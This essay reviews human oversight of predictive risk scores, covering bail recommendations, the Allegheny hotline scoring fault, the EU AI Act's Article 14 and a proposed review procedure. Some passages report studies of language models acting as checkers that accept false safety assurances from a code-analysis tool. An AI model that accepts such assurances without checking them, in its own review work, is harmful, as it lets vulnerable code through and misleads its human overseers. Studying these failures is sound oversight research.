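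A recommendation can also affect judges separately from the prediction behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect less blame if a released defendant commits a crime, because they can point to the recommendation they followed.

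An override in the record could mean that the professional knew a decisive fact the score left out, wrongly believed they did, had a different view of the decision's purpose, or feared blame. A decision that follows the score is just as ambiguous. A judge who detains a high-risk defendant in election week may appear to show automation bias, though she may have no faith in the algorithm and simply fear being blamed for a release.

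### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to an experiment that would be unethical to run deliberately. In August 2016, the county began giving its hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for each report of child abuse or neglect, to help them decide which to investigate. The score reflects the chance that the child will be placed in care or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of placement is high enough, the system flags the call, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

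The county later found that the system had been miscalculating some inputs, often by returning a zero where a family had a record. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers used more than the displayed score to decide which calls to investigate. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting false alarms, investigating 57% of the calls flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged calls.

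De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the family's records, had heard the call themselves, and had learnt the job before the tool existed. The fault created what Meehl called broken-leg cases, because the model had lost facts that were on the workers' own screens. This is good evidence that people can catch an error when they have the right information. It is weaker evidence that they can catch errors the model makes with correct data, and workers trained after the tool arrived might not look as carefully.

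Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) acknowledge in a later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, that the fault didn't affect calls at random either. A false zero matters only for a family that has a record. Among calls with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. If workers had only recognized the error, they would have treated both kinds of call alike. The higher odds suggest that these families worried them for other reasons, so the 60% overstates how well they detected wrong scores.

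The later analysis also found a slight automation bias around the flags. When a flag should have appeared but didn't, the odds of an investigation fell by about 20%. A flag shown by mistake seemed to double the odds, though that estimate is very uncertain. Some of this effect may have had little to do with trust in the tool, since rejecting a flag meant going to a supervisor.

### Testing whether an expert knows something more

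Experts can help when a model was built to predict the wrong outcome, as well as when they have evidence it lacks. The Allegheny model predicts whether a child will be placed in care, but a child can be in danger in a family that needs help rather than separation. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues found calls that hotline workers treated as high risk but that models trained to predict placement did not score as high risk. They propose training models on the experts' decisions wherever the experts are consistent. They acknowledge that experts can also be consistent because they share a bias, like the clinicians who agreed about suspicious eyes in drawings.

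Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) offer a more direct test in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They first sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can usefully predict the outcome. They then check whether the expert's judgement is still related to the outcome within each group.

Suppose a model gives 200 patients the same 40% chance of a collapsed lung, and a doctor thinks half of them have one. If 60% of the patients she picks have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of the rest, her judgment adds information that isn't in the model's score. If the rate is 40% in both groups, her judgment adds nothing for these patients, even if she is an excellent doctor. Alur and colleagues found that in one X-ray task, doctors could improve on the algorithms for nearly 30% of patients, although they were no more accurate on average.

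The test works well for X-rays because a diagnosis doesn't change whether the lung has collapsed. On a child abuse hotline, the worker decides whether anyone visits the home, and the visit may make the child safer. An agency that ran the same test on its investigated calls would leave out every family its workers decided not to visit.

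## Rules and designs for human oversight of predictive models

Some laws require organisations to let a person overrule a predictive model. Overruling improves predictions only if the person can tell good output from bad, but about 90% of the bail judges in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm they overrode. European Union law has two main rules of this kind, one that has applied since 2018 and one that the EU has postponed.

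### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly serious way, such as by refusing them a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

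An organisation might try to escape the rule by having an employee approve every output, so that no decision is "solely" automated. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit agency's automatic score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that sorts job applications and some systems that score people for credit. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying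 on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 warns about over-reliance but doesn't mention undue distrust or selective adherence. A reviewer who dismisses every score she dislikes may be failing to interpret the output correctly, but she isn't showing automation bias.

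Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act focuses on companies that provide a system and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider could put a clear warning in the manual, but a bank using the system could still give its staff 30 seconds per case. Awareness may not help much either, since the national risk analysts still thought they were less biased than other people after their training.

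### Which duties apply now

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed it. These are the dates as of December 2026:

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Unchanged |
| AI Act's ban on some predictions of individual crime | February 2025 | Unchanged |
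| AI Act's duty to support staff's AI literacy | February 2025 | Unchanged, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Article 14, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as surgical robots | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates for high-risk systems, so Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Once it does, it will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

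The AI literacy duty applies, but the amendment softened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, whereas they now have to take measures to support staff's AI literacy without guaranteeing a particular level. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, but the details of Article 22 of the GDPR may change because the Commission proposed rewording it in a separate package in November 2025.

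One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow an official EU standard are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. By October 2026 only one such standard existed, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14.

### Green's case against oversight duties

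In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that research shows people mostly can't do this well, and that neither training nor explanations reliably help.

Green argues that the oversight duty protects bad systems, because an agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can point to the employee who checks it and avoid the question of whether the algorithm is good enough to use. If a decision goes wrong, the employee may get the blame instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

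The AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, but it exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. Requiring those facts is a safeguard, but if Green is right, the human assessment may add little protection.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead.

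His claim about people's abilities has good support on average, though some of the bail judges beat the algorithm. The claim that oversight protects bad systems is harder to test, because that would require knowing which algorithms agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have offered human oversight as a safeguard.

### What a human can add

Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes besides improving average accuracy. A person may have information that the model lacks, like the hotline workers who had heard the call. A person can also be held responsible for the decision and can hear an appeal.

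Responsibility is the weakest of these. Gitau (2026) writes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that it is still unresolved whether the doctor, the developer or the hospital is responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient. Gitau also warns that pathologists who leave routine work to AI may gradually lose the skill they need to check it. Holding them responsible once they have lost that skill would come close to the blame-shifting that Green describes.

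Reviewing appeals is more promising than checking every output, because people who appeal often have a reason to. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who checks every output improves on it only if she is more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is wrong in 30% of appealed cases, a reviewer who checks only those cases needs to be just over 2.3 times as likely (0.7/0.3). The person appealing may also give the reviewer facts that the model never had.

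But appeals correct only the mistakes that somebody knows about and wants to dispute. A customer rejected by a bank may appeal, but a child in danger whose family got a low risk score almost certainly won't.

These replies don't refute Green, who would accept oversight that an agency could show to work. Whether it works depends partly on its design.

### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer can record an initial judgement before seeing the model's score, so that the score doesn't influence it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced over-reliance on an AI system's advice more than simply explaining the advice did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so busy staff might resist them.

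*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) reports a small study of experts. Researchers who study how language models work split a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", then have other language models describe what each feature responds to. DECODE is a tool for checking those descriptions. It shows examples of text that activate a feature, along with the points on which three language models agree.

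Three experts used it for about two hours each. Two consistently formed a view from the examples before looking at the models' consensus, and they did not anchor on it. The third read the consensus first and later reversed three labels. In one case the consensus was "missing". The expert looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and rejected the description, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" that fitted it. The consensus had led the expert to search too narrowly, rather than to trust it too much.

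Kim and colleagues conclude that such tools should make people look at the evidence first. The advice is reasonable, but results from three people who chose their own order can't establish it. The reversals also show only the mistakes that the third expert noticed.

The third expert, who anchored, was no less accurate overall than the other two. One of the researchers prepared reference labels with help from a language model. Measured against these, the third expert's hand-assigned labels scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others' scored 0.60 and 0.63. The third expert was also the fastest, at about 40 seconds per label compared with 47 and 55. With only three experts, none of these differences means much.

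Combining the experts' labels had a clearer benefit. A simple model extended each expert's labels to all 16,384 features, and the resulting sets scored between 0.37 and 0.41, while the combined set scored 0.62. Most of the improvement came from having more features labelled by hand, and little came from majority votes, although only 33 features had labels from more than one expert. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for Article 14's two-person rule, under which two people check the same match.

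Having a reviewer judge a case before she sees the score can also fail if she then forgets her first view. In Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, showing people distracting details later made little difference to their final assessments. A reviewer should at least have to explain any change from her recorded view.

### Language models as checkers

An organisation could have a language model help a human overseer by checking another tool's output. The model couldn't replace the overseer, because Article 14 requires "natural persons". *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether language models rely too much on a security tool.

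The study used 916 pairs of computer functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Eleven model configurations classified functions as safe or unsafe, mostly with the help of notes from a program that analyses code. Some of the notes falsely reported that a vulnerable function contained a safety check (a false assurance) or that a repaired function lacked one (a false alarm).

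The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the warning led it to locate the check. Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any.

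The models seem to have accepted assurances without checking them. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so a separate check can introduce new errors.

The pattern didn't hold for one model, which called almost every function vulnerable and hardly changed its answers in response to either kind of false note. Nine of the eleven configurations ran without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that use it.

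If people respond to low and high risk scores as most of these models responded to assurances and alarms, they will examine high scores carefully and accept low ones with little scrutiny. This is consistent with the hotline workers' slight tendency to investigate less when a flag was wrongly absent.

### Showing the case against the score

Liu and Gao tried several ways to make deepseek-chat less trusting. These are the results of four of them on a set of functions they used for development:

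| Design | Change in detection with false assurances |
|---|---|
| Judge without the notes, then reconsider with them | +5 points |
| Check each note separately and hide the refuted ones | +6 points |
| Check each note separately and show which ones the code contradicts | +13 points |
| Judge first, then see which notes the code contradicts | +6 points |

In a later test on 300 new pairs, the best design raised detection from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, detection rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. The design needs twice as many calls to the model.

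Judging first helped less here than in Buçinca's experiment with people, but it was the only one of these designs that made true notes measurably more useful. A language model also has no reputation to protect, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how people would behave.

Evidence from people is mixed. In Recchia's experiment, reading an argument for each answer helped people on the questions the model got wrong, but it worsened their Brier scores. A weak counterargument could also lead reviewers to reject a correct risk score. The language models' results suggest showing reviewers specific, checkable facts that contradict the score instead of a general argument for the opposite conclusion.

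### Error rates and reasons for overriding

Telling users how often a model is wrong is meant to reduce both over-reliance and undue distrust. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues found that auditors respond to a tool's false alarm rate. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, showing the model's confidence in each prediction helped people judge when to trust it but didn't make their final decisions more accurate, possibly because they had no knowledge that would help in the cases where the model was unsure.

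Showing a model's confidence at least reveals close calls. In Gitau's example, a model gives a 52% probability that a cell is the type that doctors count to diagnose a blood cancer, and 48% that it is something else. Software usually displays only the more probable label, so a pathologist can't see that the two probabilities are nearly equal.

Another design requires written reasons for an override, to discourage people from departing from the model on a hunch. But this makes agreeing with the model the easier option, as may have happened on the Allegheny hotline, where rejecting a flag meant going to a supervisor.

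Gitau proposes making disagreement easy and requiring doctors to document that they confirm a recommendation before it enters the medical record, but the paper doesn't test this. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) offers some support. Its experiment found that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But filling in a box on every case is different from being accountable, and a hurried reviewer may paste in the same sentence each time.

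### Fewer indicators and fixed thresholds

Showing fewer indicators is meant to prevent dilution and the false confidence that comes from a long list. In Liu and Gao's experiment, showing deepseek-chat all the true notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, and showing only the relevant ones raised it by 6. Either gain could be due to chance. True notes about irrelevant operations did no harm, so there was no sign of dilution.

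When Liu and Gao deleted all the assurances and kept the warnings, the model caught 10 percentage points fewer vulnerabilities in the cases where the notes had been true. An agency that hides every reassuring fact from its reviewers might likewise withhold information they need.

Fixing the threshold for action before anyone opens a case prevents a reviewer from moving it to suit her view. The argument for this rule is mainly statistical. The drawback is that two nearly identical cases on either side of the threshold get different treatment.

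Organisations should also decide in advance how they will judge an oversight design. Liu and Gao at first thought that rewriting the tool's assurances as claims to verify worked well. Detection with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. When they repeated the test on functions they hadn't used to choose the design, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. An agency that pilots several designs and adopts the one that scores best could easily make the same mistake.

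### A review procedure for one risk score

Suppose a child protection agency gets 10,000 reports a year, and its risk score has the same record as the invented indicator from earlier. The score flags 1,050 reports, 60 of which involve serious harm, and clears 8,950, 40 of which involve serious harm. The agency knows this from investigating a random sample of both groups.

Before the year starts, the agency defines harm as what an investigation finds, because later events depend on whether anyone stepped in. It also decides that missing a harmful case is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. It should therefore investigate whenever the odds of harm are above 1 to 100. This sets how strong a new fact must be to overrule the score:

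to dismiss a flag: (60/990) ÷ (1/100) ≈ 6.1

to investigate a cleared report: (1/100) ÷ (40/8,910) ≈ 2.2

A reviewer should dismiss a flag only if she finds a fact that is at least 6.1 times as common among harmless flagged cases as among harmful ones. To investigate a case that the score cleared, she needs a fact only 2.2 times as common among harmful cleared cases as among harmless ones.

The reviewer first reads each file without the score and writes down her own estimate. The agency mixes 1,050 randomly chosen cleared reports in with the flagged ones so that she can't assume every file was flagged. The cleared reports should include about five of the 40 harmful cases that the score missed. At five minutes per file, this first reading takes 175 hours a year.

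She then sees the score, its track record, and any facts in the file that contradict it. Suppose the score flagged a family because of the father's history of violence, but she knows that he moved abroad last month. She guesses that such a move is four times as common in harmless flagged cases as in harmful ones. This lowers the risk from 5.7% to about 1.5%, which is still high enough that the agency should investigate.

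If she finds instead that the violent record belongs to another man with the same name, she should correct the data and have the system recalculate the score. She gives a short reason for accepting or overruling the score. When her first estimate and the score would lead to different decisions, a colleague who has seen neither also reads the file.

Finally, the agency has to check its reviewers. Suppose they dismiss 500 flags in a year. By the agency's own estimate of the costs, dismissing them is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1% of the cases, or five, are harmful. To find out, the agency must investigate some of the dismissed cases. If five were harmful, a random sample of 225 would miss all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). So the agency would have to investigate nearly half of the dismissed cases, and find no harm in any of them, to be reasonably sure that its reviewers were helping.

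Spreading the check over five years would reduce the sample to about 57 cases a year. The agency would get the kind of evidence Green wants, but only after five years, and only if it kept the same model and threshold throughout.
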